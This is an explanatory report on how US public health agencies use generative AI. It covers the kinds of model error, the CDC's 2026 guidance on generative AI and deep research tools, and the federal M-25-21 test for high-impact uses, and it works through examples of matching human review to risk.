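# Matching human review to risk when public health agencies use generative AI

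## What generative AI does for public health agencies, and how it errs

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or code in response to an instruction. Public health agencies use it mostly for text tasks, such as drafting reports and advisories, summarising meetings, translating messages, helping to code records and answering routine questions. These uses rely on large language models ("models" for short), which developers train to continue a text plausibly. A plausible continuation can be false and still read as smoothly as a true one, so agencies have to decide how much checking each use needs. Some texts need only an ordinary read-through by the person who asked for the draft, while others need a review process that the agency has set in advance.

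### What public health agencies write

A public health agency looks after the health of a population, whereas a clinic treats individual patients. Harrison, Tatton and colleagues (2026), in *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice*, sort the work into three domains: health improvement (healthier living and fewer inequalities), health protection (infectious disease and emergencies) and health care public health (safe, effective and fair health services). The US federal public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), has a longer list, *10 Essential Public Health Services* (revised in 2020), which includes monitoring the population's health, investigating hazards, informing the public and using legal and regulatory powers.

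Nearly all of a public health agency's work involves writing. Surveillance, the continuous collection and analysis of health data to detect and follow disease, starts with case reports from laboratories and clinics. Staff read the free-text notes, assign codes and write bulletins. When cases cluster, investigators interview patients about what they ate and whom they met, then turn the interviews into a timeline and a situation report. Inspectors visit restaurants or nursing homes and write up findings that name the rule a facility has broken, and the facility can lose its licence as a result. Other staff read research and write guidance for doctors and schools, which communications teams rewrite in plain language, often in several languages.

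CDC's *Considerations for Generative AI in Public Health* describes how state and local agencies already use generative AI, which it treats as a drafting aid rather than an authority. In a 2025 CDC survey, agencies that had adopted AI reported using it to draft and edit documents, summarise meeting recordings, write or correct code and prepare messages, and some were piloting chatbots. Several agencies have also tried using it to redact sensitive information. *Transforming Public Health Practice with Artificial Intelligence* also describes using AI to write epidemiological reports automatically, and chatbots that local health departments used to answer questions about testing, vaccines and isolation during the COVID-19 pandemic.

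### How a model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the instruction and the text so far to calculate a probability for each possible next token, adds one of the likelier ones to the text, and repeats. If the text so far is "The vaccination clinic opens at", common opening times get high probabilities, and the model may well write one of them even if the clinic's real hours were in neither the training text nor the instruction.

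The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit a vast body of text. In post-training, they adjust it further with examples and graded answers to make it more useful and reduce errors. Both stages tend to favour true statements, but the basic procedure has no step that checks a finished sentence against the facts. Fluency is easier to learn than facts because the training text contains enormous numbers of well-formed sentences but may include a particular fact only once or never. Good wording is therefore very weak evidence that a statement is true. Many products now also search the web or read documents that the user supplies. This helps by adding relevant facts to the text that the model continues, but the model still writes by the same steps.

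The usual technical name for the resulting falsehoods is confabulation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it in NIST AI 600-1, the 2024 generative AI companion to its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. The definition also covers output that departs from the user's input or contradicts something the system generated earlier. It includes false citations and false chains of reasoning, which do extra damage because they appear to support the answer. Most people say "hallucination", a word that some commenters told NIST attributes human traits to software.

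NIST traces confabulation to the way models predict the next word. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a more general account, which does not depend on word-by-word prediction. They begin with a yes-or-no task: given a statement, is it valid or an error? A model's own probabilities can serve as a classifier for this task, with any statement above a certain probability counting as valid. Kalai and colleagues prove that, leaving aside some correction terms that are usually small,

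rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × rate of misclassified statements.

When facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, such a classifier can do little better than guess at random. Its misclassification rate approaches one half, and the bound on generated errors approaches 100%. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes. Public health files contain many facts of this kind, such as one county's case count for one week or a clinic's telephone number.

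A model could avoid all such errors by answering "I don't know". Post-training does not teach this well enough, which Kalai and colleagues blame on how models are graded. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average and an abstention earns none, so guessing is never the worse choice. If a wrong answer lost a point, a guess would earn 2*p* − 1 on average and would beat abstaining only when *p* exceeded one half. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example in which ranking by accuracy favors an older model that makes far more errors. On one factual test, the older o4-mini gave 24% right answers and 75% wrong ones, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 22% right answers and 26% wrong ones and abstained on 52% of the questions.

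### Four kinds of error

In an imaginary outbreak file, investigators interviewed 40 wedding guests. Twelve had fallen ill, 9 of those 12 had eaten the chicken salad, and laboratory results are pending. A model summarising this file can go wrong in at least four ways.

Generative AI can invent a finding, such as that the laboratory found salmonella. Invention is what most people mean by hallucination. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of AI-written instructions for patients leaving hospital, offers a workable test for it, which is whether the output contains clinical information that the reference text neither states nor implies. Inventions can be specific and plausible. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots in May 2025 for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, without web search, they got three different titles, all believable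 but incorrect.

A summary can leave out that laboratory results are pending and still contain only true sentences. Omission therefore does not fit well under confabulation, and a reviewer who looks only for false statements will miss it. Omissions are also common. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026), a review of generative AI in hospital paperwork, describes a pilot in which an AI tool drafted notes of medical consultations. Of 356 notes, 18% had omissions and 11.5% had hallucinations.

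"The chicken salad caused the outbreak" is an overstatement, because the file shows that most of the ill guests had eaten the salad but not how many of the healthy ones had. Research summaries are prone to the same fault, since the qualifications that limit a finding are easy to drop. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Three of the models generalised too broadly in 26% to 73% of cases, and explicitly asking for accuracy did not fix the problem in most of the ten.

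Those models are old now, but current ones have a related fault. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) put 40 research questions from newly accepted papers to leading models. When asked for a judgement, GPT-6 Astra correctly classed 98% of the questions as unstudied, but it stated this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. That share rose to 95% when Zyskind assembled a fixed answer from the model's own judgement and separate checks of the cited papers. The ordinary answers of the models tested also tended to overstate what related papers had established.

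Finally, the summary may say that 40% of guests fell ill, when 12 out of 40 is 30%. Miscalculation covers wrong counts, sums, rates and conversions. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. For arithmetic, many products now have the model write and run a short program. Wang and Wang report that this works better than the model alone for queries on structured patient records, but a program can still add correctly and use the wrong column.

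### Likelihood, consequence and detection

Error rates depend heavily on the task. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that larger models rarely hallucinated when extracting predefined items from single research papers, while smaller models did so more often.

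Questions that a model has to answer from memory are harder. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall updated in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% correct and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, it got about 12% wrong. Gemini 4 has the lowest hallucination rate, about 4%, but Artificial Analysis calculates that rate only over responses that were not correct, so it is not the share of all answers that are false.

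None of these rates measures how much harm an error would cause. NIST defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how serious its consequences are, and researchers have measured probability far more than severity. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, only one of which analysed the harm that errors might cause to patients. Averages can also mislead. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* tested two older models on 100 visits and found that their inventions and omissions had low potential for harm on average. But in the pilot of 356 notes, 5.3% had an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), who held focus groups on vaccines, opioid use disorder and partner violence, add in *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language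 Model Adoption* that the consequences of bad information depend on the health issue and who receives it.

Detection is a separate matter again: would the person who reads the draft notice? Two examples show how far apart the answers can lie.

A model summarising a long planning meeting may credit a proposal to the wrong department. Such errors are quite likely, since recordings are unclear and people interrupt each other. The harm is minor, such as an irritated email, and anyone who attended can spot the mistake. The CDC describes a state health department that used generative AI on the transcripts of more than 60 hours of such meetings. This took about 1.5 hours, compared with an estimated seven hours per session for manual review, and staff still pulled out the key quotations, clarified poor audio and confirmed the themes.

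Suppose the model drafts an advisory on treating children after exposure to an infection. The guideline (imaginary, like the drug) gives 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, split into three doses. The draft gives 30 milligrams per kilogram three times a day, which triples the amount. A model given the guideline may make this mistake very rarely, but clinics would act on it. Nothing in the sentence looks wrong, so a communications officer would probably miss it. A pharmacist might hesitate, and anyone who compared the draft with the guideline would find the error in a minute.

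Suppose, for illustration, that one meeting summary in five contains an error and that readers miss half of these errors. An agency that produces one summary a week then circulates about five faulty ones a year and hardly notices. Now suppose that one advisory in 200 gives a wrong dose and that readers also miss half of these errors. An agency that produces one advisory a week then sends out a wrong dose about once every eight years. Few health officers would accept that, even though an advisory is 40 times less likely to contain a wrong dose than a summary is to contain an error.

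### Human review and defined review processes

Human review means that a person checks an output before anyone uses it, whether by glancing at it or by comparing it line by line with the source. In a defined review process, the agency decides beforehand who checks the output, what source and standard they use, what record they keep and who approves the result. For the advisory, a pharmacist might compare every number, unit and interval with the current guideline and record which version they used, and the medical officer would then sign the advisory. The meeting summary needs a read-through by someone who attended.

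Wang and Wang give a practical reason for agencies to specify in advance who reviews which output, when, and how problems reach someone with authority. In the pilot of 356 notes, users changed a median of 9% of the text. Such a low figure may mean that the drafts were good, that the review was superficial, or that the reviewers showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An agency that has not specified its review process cannot tell these explanations apart.

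Thorough checking also uses up some of the time the software saves. In another hospital study that Wang and Wang describe, the median time to complete a rehabilitation discharge summary fell from 23 to 10 minutes, but 9 of the 11 summaries in a safety sample had at least one error that a therapist needed to check. An agency that checked every text this thoroughly would lose much of the benefit, and reviewers with too much to read may become careless.

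### How little evidence comes from practice

Most of the figures above come from hospitals and laboratory tests, because public health agencies have published little about their own use. Harrison and colleagues looked for reports of AI tools that public health professionals in high-income countries had actually used. They screened 5,400 records, read 155 in full and included 8. A companion review by the same group had found 67 reports describing 44 potential uses.

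The 8 reports cover chatbots, symptom checkers, a forecast of demand for health services and tools for sifting research papers. Harrison and colleagues identify only two of the tools as generative or built on a large language model: S.A.R.A.H., a World Health Organization chatbot that gave health information to the public, and CareCall, which telephones socially isolated people in South Korea. None of the reports examines staff using generative AI to draft, summarise or translate documents, which is what agencies tell the CDC they mostly use it for. Most of the reports did not evaluate effectiveness robustly, and their results were mixed.

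The review has limits. Harrison and colleagues excluded outbreaks, saying that other researchers had already studied AI there extensively, so their count omits some of the work where an error could do the most harm. Their search ended on 24 July 2025, and the article appeared in October 2026, by which time agencies could buy much stronger models. All 8 reports came from larger organisations. Smaller health departments may be using the tools without writing journal articles about it, and the CDC's survey suggests that many are.

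## The CDC's advice to state and local agencies

On 12 March 2026, the CDC released two short guides that health departments can use for advice on generative AI. One is *Considerations for Generative AI in Public Health*, the source of several examples above. The other, *Considerations for Agentic Research in Public Health*, covers deep research tools, which are AI agents that search many sources by themselves and write a report with citations. Both came out with the agency's first AI strategy, according to FedScoop's *CDC releases AI strategy, guidance with eye toward ‘agentic’ uses*. Travis Hoppe, the CDC's acting chief AI officer, told FedScoop that guidance on this technology was among the things the agency's partners asked for most.

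The CDC funds and advises state and local health departments but does not run them, and its guides offer principles as a model, "not requirements". According to *Considerations for GenAI Adoption*, a slide presentation by Rogers, the CDC's acting deputy chief AI officer, the agency drew on its own use of the tools and on outside comments, including those of a work group of state and territorial epidemiologists.

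The CDC's *AI Strategy*, which runs to fiscal year 2030, commits the agency to "risk-based oversight" and to controls in proportion to risk for the outside companies' AI systems it uses. It does not set out risk levels or specify who should check what.

### Conditions and principles

The CDC considers an agency ready for generative AI when it has clear uses with measurable outcomes, secure tools, support from its leaders and enough staff to monitor the work. The productivity gains should also serve the agency's mission, and existing governance should be able to take on the review of AI. The CDC gives seven reasons to wait. Four are a lack of governance structure, open legal or privacy questions, a lack of training, and key offices that haven't been consulted. The other three concern checking: a lack of people to review and verify outputs, high-risk applications without safeguards, and a timeline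 too short for expert review.

This advice is probably still right, though it is awkward for an understaffed department that has much to gain from faster drafting but few people to read the drafts. Ben Rogers, who gave the slide presentation, told a conference that human review matters only if the reviewer has the right expertise and enough time. Without both, employees may simply approve what the AI produces, according to GovCIO Media's *AI Drives Federal Efficiency Gains but Magnifies Existing Challenges*.

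The CDC then gives six principles:

- Mission alignment: tie each use to a clear public health goal.
- Human oversight: review every output before use, and make a person accountable for the final product.
- Safety and reliability: check outputs for accuracy, completeness and invented or misleading content, and confirm that the citations are valid.
- Scientific integrity: keep out fabrication and plagiarism, and note limits and uncertainties.
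- Disclosure: tell readers about the use of generative AI in public-facing or significant internal products.
- Security and privacy: put non-public data only into systems that the agency has approved, with explicit authorisation.

The word "completeness" is useful because it covers omissions. But the principles apply one rule to everything. A meeting summary and a dosing advisory both need "review", and the list includes no guidance on how the two reviews should differ.

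The CDC gives more specific advice for deep research. A qualified reviewer should verify sources, facts and conclusions, and staff should save their prompts (the instructions they give the tool) and keep track of the outputs. That covers much of a defined review process, but not the standard a report has to meet. The CDC is also inconsistent about how firm this advice is. Its list of suitable tasks makes expert validation a condition for using the results in decisions or public communication, but its tips on writing prompts only suggest that agencies "consider" it.

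### Sixty hours of planning meetings

In the most detailed example, a state department used AI to summarise transcripts of more than 60 hours of planning meetings, in which leaders and programme staff discussed modernising the department's data. The AI also identified recurring needs and themes across the meetings. Staff told the CDC that this took roughly 1.5 hours, compared with seven hours per session by hand.

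The CDC does not say whether the 1.5 hours cover one session or all of them, or whether they include the staff's own checks. If they cover one session, the department saved 5.5 hours per session, or 79%. If they cover all the sessions, it saved far more, since 30 two-hour sessions, for example, would have taken 210 hours by hand. If they cover one session without the checks, and the checks took another two hours, the saving would fall to 3.5 hours. The department supplied these numbers itself, and the seven hours are an estimate. The figures are good evidence that the tool helped, but they don't reliably show how much time it saved.

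Staff checked the quotations, the poor audio and the themes, which suits the task fairly well. A quotation has to match what someone said, and poor audio can cause errors in the transcript the model uses. Confirming the themes is a weaker check, because it shows whether the listed themes are real but not whether one is missing. If staff from rural clinics complained about faxed laboratory reports in three sessions and the summary left this out, a reviewer who read only the summary would not notice. The department could send the summary to the people who attended and ask what is missing.

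The CDC describes this and its other examples from state and local agencies as low-risk. That label seems right for the meetings but is harder to accept for redaction, where one missed name can expose a patient, or for the health advisories and multilingual messages that local departments draft with AI. Departments send those messages through their usual communications and leadership review. This is a safeguard, but a reviewer who does not read Vietnamese cannot check the Vietnamese version. When such work is low-risk, that is partly because people review it, so the label does not justify reviewing it less.

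### What deep research tools are good for

A chatbot typically answers from its training or from a few searches. A deep research tool first plans the work and may ask the user to clarify the question. It then searches the web in several rounds, changes its plan based on what it finds, and writes up the results with citations. Hoppe told FedScoop that CDC staff commonly spend three or four hours learning about a subject, and the agency uses the tool for this kind of work.

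The CDC bases its advice on an internal evaluation during 2025, when it worked with OpenAI, the maker of the tool it was piloting. According to DistilINFO, a federal inventory of AI uses cites an internal study in which 94% of prompts produced high-quality reports, most within 30 minutes. That is encouraging, but a report can be good overall and still misstate one source or miss an important one. Hoppe also said the agency had found many places where the tool fell short.

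The CDC recommends deep research for tasks with a clear scope, such as comparing policies across several states or following a trend over a set period. The sources should be open and rich in information, like state statutes, news articles and public dashboards. Suitable products include background for grant applications, community health assessments and briefings for legislators, as well as first drafts that feed into health advisories or strategic plans. In one sample prompt, the user asks for a summary of recent news about outbreaks of a named disease, with the regions affected and the severity. A reviewer can check each item in the summary because each outbreak has a date, a place and an article to open.

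### Why the CDC excludes some tasks

The CDC explains each exclusion in a line or two. The reasons are clearer when you consider how the tools work and what a reviewer would have to do.

The CDC excludes work that needs statistical precision or reproducible results, such as calculating how often a disease occurs or modelling an outbreak. Suppose a county of 60,000 people has 30 new cases in a year, a rate of 50 per 100,000. A deep research tool might take the 30 cases from a press release and the population from a page about the county's largest city, which has 40,000 people, and so report a rate of 75 per 100,000. Both sources are real and correctly cited, so a reviewer who only opened the links could easily miss the mistake. A second run might find different pages and give a third figure, whereas an analyst who runs the same program on the same data gets the same answer each time. The exclusion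 still allows staff to have AI write or correct analysis code, as many agencies already do, because a colleague can test the code and run it again.

The CDC's examples of legal, clinical and ethical judgement are interpreting laws and issuing clinical guidance. A reviewer can check a quotation against a statute in a minute, but a lawyer checking whether the statute lets a health officer close a particular school has to work through the exceptions, the court decisions and the facts, which amounts to doing the job again. The same is true of checking whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for pregnant patients. AI saves little time on such questions if the reviewer does this work properly, and a reviewer who doesn't is in effect leaving the decision to the tool. A person also has to be accountable for the result, because software can't be.

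*Full literature reviews.* Deep research reports and literature reviews use different methods, though they can look much alike. For their review of AI in public health practice, Harrison and colleagues searched four databases for a fixed period and set rules for what to include. Two people screened the reports independently, and a second person checked the data that the first had extracted. Readers can see what the search covered and repeat it. A deep research tool follows the leads that its searches turn up and stops when it has enough for an answer. Its citations show what it found, but not which studies it missed. If it missed the studies in which a treatment failed, its summary will be too favourable even if every sentence matches a source.

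*Restricted and sensitive data.* The CDC excludes two kinds of data. The first is paywalled journals, and health records and surveillance databases that need a login. The tool cannot read these, so it writes its report from open sources, and a reader may not notice the gap. The second is personal and health information, which staff could give to the tool, but doing so might expose it to an outside company. Expert review of the finished report cannot undo that exposure, so staff have to keep this information out of the prompt.

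The CDC advises against using deep research when there is too little time to refine the prompt, verify the output and get an expert's review. A deep research tool can write a report in half an hour, but it does not make the checking faster. An official who needs a briefing by noon and receives a 20-page report at 11.30 can read some of it but verify almost none. In an outbreak, that official would do better to ask a narrower question or call someone who knows the subject.

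The CDC also warns against vague or contradictory prompts, which make invented or incomplete results more likely but, unlike the other exclusions, are easy to fix.

### The savings estimates

The CDC supports its advice with results from its own internal chatbot. In the generative AI guide, the CDC estimates that the chatbot saves more than 41,000 staff hours a year. On a page about the chatbot, the CDC puts the figure at 41,460 hours and also reports savings of more than $3.7 million in labour costs and a benefit of $6.27 for each dollar invested, a return of 527%. One team used the chatbot to analyse 4,500 quarterly reports from grant recipients, which saved an estimated 5,500 hours and $500,000.

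These estimates come from an internal analysis that the CDC has not published and that GovCIO Media dates to June 2025. The CDC does list the inputs: tokens, types of task, industry benchmarks on time savings, estimated labour rates, and the costs of implementation, infrastructure, the platform, training and adoption. The list suggests that the analysts multiplied the amount of use by the time a chatbot is supposed to save on such tasks, rather than timing CDC staff with and without the chatbot.

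The list does not include review time. The estimate may still account for it, if the benchmarks came from studies that timed whole jobs including the checking, but outsiders cannot tell. The CDC counts more than 3 million chats, so the estimated saving of 41,460 hours works out to about 50 seconds per chat. If the benchmarks leave out checking, and staff spend an average of one minute per chat on it, the checking takes 50,000 hours, which is more than the estimated saving. This calculation is rough because the count of chats may cover a longer period than the savings do, and some chats, such as brainstorming, need hardly any checking.

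Other agencies' estimates are no more reliable than the CDC's, which works out at about four hours saved a year for each of its more than 10,000 users. The chief information officer of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the main federal health insurance programmes, estimates a saving of about five and a half hours per person per week, according to MeriTalk. Different jobs and tools could explain some of that gap, but hardly all of it. A health department that wants a number for its budget would do better to time a few of its own tasks, from the first prompt to the approved text.

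### Where the guides leave agencies guessing

The CDC states that "higher-risk uses require defined oversight processes" but does not list those uses or describe such a process. Its footnotes cite two NIST documents and a federal memorandum, M-25-21, which defines high-impact AI for federal agencies but does not bind counties.

Suppose a nurse manager wants a chatbot to draft letters telling people exposed to measles how long to stay at home. The manager could reasonably class this as low-risk, since the CDC includes plain-language advisories among its low-risk examples, or as higher-risk, since a wrong number of days could spread the disease or keep a healthy person off work. The deep research guide does not resolve this, because it accepts first drafts of health advisories but excludes clinical guidance, which many advisories contain. Someone must review the letter in either case, but only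 the higher-risk classification would lead the manager to decide in advance who checks the number of days against the current rule.

The CDC excludes legal decisions, but one of its sample prompts makes the boundary even less clear. The prompt is for reviewing an agreement, and its stated purpose is to identify legal considerations and highlight areas that usually need a lawyer's review. Yet it asks the tool to determine the legal risks and "decide whether it is impermissible for CDC to agree to certain terms". It also tells the tool to treat a draft as final. A user who copied the prompt would get a decision with citations, the kind of output most likely to discourage a busy official from consulting a lawyer.

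The prompt includes a request for reasons and sources, which a lawyer could check, and the CDC advises expert review of outputs in general. But the exclusion and the prompt contradict each other as written. A prompt that fitted the exclusion would omit the word "decide" and have the tool list the clauses on liability, payment and data ownership, quote each one, and name the laws a lawyer should consult.

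A laboratory example has a milder form of the same fault. Its stated purpose is to outline validation steps that an expert must review, but the prompt is a request for the tool to make a method for analysing genetic data comply with the federal rules for clinical laboratories.

### The case for leaving the detail to agencies

The CDC has good reasons not to write a national list of higher-risk uses. Risk depends more on what people do with a text than on the kind of task. A list that put all translation in one class would give a notice about clinic parking the same risk as instructions for a child's medicine. Agencies also differ in staffing. A state department may have its own lawyers, pharmacists and translators, while a rural county may have only a handful of employees and be unable to follow a procedure that calls for four reviewers. State laws on privacy and public records also vary.

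A fixed list would also go out of date quickly. Hoppe told FedScoop that when a tool fails the CDC's criteria, the agency asks what would have to change for the tool to meet them, rather than simply rejecting it. Agencies already have procedures for clearing press releases, approving data requests and signing contracts. The CDC built its own AI governance into existing technology, data and scientific reviews, which it says reduced paperwork and sped up adoption. A local department can do the same, but only people who know its procedures can say where to add a check. Leaving that decision to them also fits the purpose of the guidance, which the CDC's *Public Health Data Strategy* for 2026 describes as helping health departments develop their own policies.

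These arguments justify leaving the final classification to agencies but not leaving out examples, since the agencies that most need examples are the least able to write their own. In *AI in Public Health Data Modernization* (2026), the Network for Public Health Law similarly writes that the departments best placed to use such resources are probably those that already have the most money and staff. It also calls for detailed guidance and describes the legal setting as opaque and confusing.

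For help with writing a policy, the CDC refers agencies to a guide from the Kansas Health Institute. The CDC could add two or three worked cases to its own advice. For a table comparing vaccination laws in several states, for example, it could suggest that an agency lawyer compare each entry with the current statute, correct or delete any that do not match, and sign and date the result. A small department could copy that procedure in an afternoon, and a large one could adapt it to its own procedures.

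## The US federal test for high-impact uses

The CDC leaves state and local agencies to decide which uses carry a higher risk. Federal agencies have a written test for this, which a county can also use. The current version is in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. The director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued it on 3 April 2025 to replace a Biden administration memorandum that had a similar test. M-25-21 defines a category called high-impact AI and lists the safeguards for it. The memorandum covers generative AI as well as older kinds of machine learning, and it binds the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the CDC's parent department.

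### The definition

AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of six things:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
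- strategic assets, including sensitive government information

An agency therefore has to judge both how serious a decision is and how far it rests on the AI's output (the principal-basis test). Vought does not define "principal", but writes "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", so a decision can have more than one. The AI's output can be one of them even when staff also looked at other evidence.

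Agencies must also presume that 15 listed groups of purposes are high-impact. Four of them relate to public health: food safety mechanisms; the transport, safety, design, development or use of hazardous chemicals or biological agents; patient diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment; and translation "when responses are legally binding" or when the exchange directly informs an agency decision. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must tell the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons.

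This presumption is weaker than it looks because the list covers AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, and an agency can rebut the presumption by denying that its AI plays that role. In effect, the list establishes that the subject is serious but leaves open how much the decision depends on the AI.

Human oversight alone doesn't take a use out of the high-impact category, even if an employee signs each decision. It still matters whether the employee has a basis for the decision other than the AI's output. A doctor who examines a patient and then looks at an AI risk score has an independent basis for the diagnosis, but an official who sees only the AI's recommendations and approves 80 of them in an hour lacks one.

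### The seven minimum practices

For each high-impact use, Vought requires an agency to do the following:

1. Test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects real use. An agency without access to the model or its code can query the service and examine the answers.
2. Write an impact assessment that covers the purpose, expected benefit, data, costs, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and dates for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews it, and the official who accepts the risk signs it.
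3. Monitor the system after deployment, with periodic human review where feasible.
4. Train the operators on the particular system, and repeat the training periodically.
5. Provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Offer people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate, and take account of what they write.

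Most of these practices apply to a system as a whole. None requires a person to compare each output with its source, and the fifth leaves agencies to decide what oversight is suitable. An agency could follow all seven and still publish a wrong dose for children if its tests included only adult doses. The independent reviewer and the signature come closest to a defined review process, but they cover the decision to use the system, not each text it produces. Appeals work well for someone who has lost a benefit but do much less for a patient harmed by a faulty advisory, who may never learn where the error came from.

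Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt in or out when possible, and the seven practices still apply where practicable. Some exemption makes sense because an agency has to try a tool to learn how often it fails, but Vought sets no maximum number of users or months for a pilot.

The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system. A written risk assessment must show that compliance would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A health agency might argue, for example, that a full assessment of a translation tool would delay warnings during an outbreak. The officer cannot delegate the decision, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and recertify the waiver every year. The agency must stop using a high-impact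 tool that does not comply unless it has an exemption or a waiver.

### Three uses

To apply the test, an agency can identify the decision that the output informs, ask whether that decision significantly affects one of the six protected things, check the list of purposes presumed to be high-impact, and finally ask whether the output is a principal basis for the decision. Three hypothetical federal cases show how much the result depends on the last step.

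Suppose staff use a model to summarise 60 studies for a committee that is about to vote on who should receive a vaccine. The recommendation plainly affects health, but no presumed purpose quite fits, since the health care entry is about patients and not advice to a whole population. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report AI summaries of long reports collectively, along with AI first drafts, unless the use is high-impact. If the members also receive the studies and an evidence table that staff compiled independently, the summary is only a convenience. If it is the only account of the evidence that most members read, it is a principal basis for their vote, however long they discuss it. This remains true if the committee only advises and the official who adopts the recommendation relies on the vote. If the summary left out the one trial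 with a safety problem, the official's decision would rest on the same gap. Exempting the summary because the official relies on the vote would also exempt almost any AI that an agency used early enough in a process.

In the second case, a tool ranks 200 possible outbreaks a week, and the team has time to investigate 20. The choice of leads clearly matters for health, but the list gives little help unless they concern contaminated food, when the food safety entry may apply. An epidemiologist reads the files for the top 20 and can drop a weak lead, so the ranking is one reason among several for investigating. Nobody opens the other 180 files, so the ranking is the whole basis for not investigating them, which makes the tool high-impact. Vought recognises this kind of harm in a section on risk, which includes cases where AI "silently declines to take an action". The team could open ten of those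 180 files at random each week to see whether the tool had ranked a real outbreak too low, which checking the top 20 more carefully would not show.

The third case is a quarantine notice. An officer orders a traveller exposed to measles to stay in one place for 21 days, and a model translates the order into Somali. High-impact is the better reading, because serving the notice is an agency action and a traveller who reads only Somali has to rely on the translation. If it gives 12 days, the traveller may leave early, infect other people and face a penalty for breaking the order. The entry on legally binding translation also seems meant for cases like this, although "responses" is an odd word for a notice. An agency that considered only the decision to quarantine would rate the use low, because the officer made that decision before the model translated anything. The review needs a second translator,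 unless the officer reads Somali. A general leaflet on measles would probably fall outside the category, even though a mistake in it could reach far more people.

### AI that shapes a decision without making it

In a footnote, Vought accepts that AI can be part of a decision process in a high-impact field without being high-impact itself, when its output is not a principal basis for the decision. But the memorandum's section on risk also covers AI that "merely informs" a decision, so the seven practices apply to a narrower set of risks than the memorandum acknowledges.

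Agencies can determine that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, for example because the AI's output is not a principal basis for a decision. Pre-employment screening is on the list of presumed purposes, but the federal personnel office advised in August 2026 that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Federal agencies listed 110 uses for 2025 that they had presumed to be high-impact and then determined were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies AI at the Brookings Institution, found that for many of these uses, agencies said the AI's output was not a principal basis for a decision. She calls the definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI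 policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis when the AI informs a human. Friedler thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

That question is easier to answer, but it would cover too many tools, including a spelling checker used to write a quarantine order. Agencies reported 3,611 uses for 2025, and if most of them needed an impact assessment and an independent reviewer, the dangerous ones would get less attention. OMB already uses wording that falls between the two. It normally leaves research AI out of the inventory, but includes it when an agency uses it "to control or significantly influence a decision or outcome about individuals". If that phrase were extended to decisions about outbreaks, it would cover the ranking tool but not the spelling checker. Agencies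 would still argue about what "significantly" means, but they could no longer exclude a tool just because a human also had other reasons for the decision.

### How HHS rated its own uses

HHS reported 447 AI uses for 2025, the most of any agency, and rated two of them high-impact. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives 445 high-impact uses for the whole government, about 12% of all reported uses. At that rate, HHS would have rated about 55 uses high-impact. The share was 59% at Veterans Affairs, 36% at Justice and 23% at Homeland Security, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. NASA also rated few of its uses high-impact, one of 425, but most of its uses are in research and development.

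The two uses HHS rated high-impact both involve identity checks, and HHS lists both as not yet deployed. One is for vetting adults who apply to care for unaccompanied migrant children, and the other is a system at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services. Neither is a public health tool. The CDC counted 103 AI uses of its own at the end of 2025 and refers readers to the HHS inventory for details, so no CDC use appears to have the rating.

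HHS had also lowered its earlier ratings. For 2024 it put four uses in the categories that the Biden administration had created for AI affecting rights or safety. None of the four is now high-impact:

- One tool extracts information about the parents of separated children from notices written as free text. HHS presumed it to be high-impact and then determined that it was not, because the tool is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and its output is not a principal basis for a decision.
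- Another was for triaging reports about the safety of children released from federal care. The 2024 entry included recommendations on which reports to handle first. A similar 2025 entry, which may be the same tool, mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. HHS gave much the same reason for not rating it high-impact.
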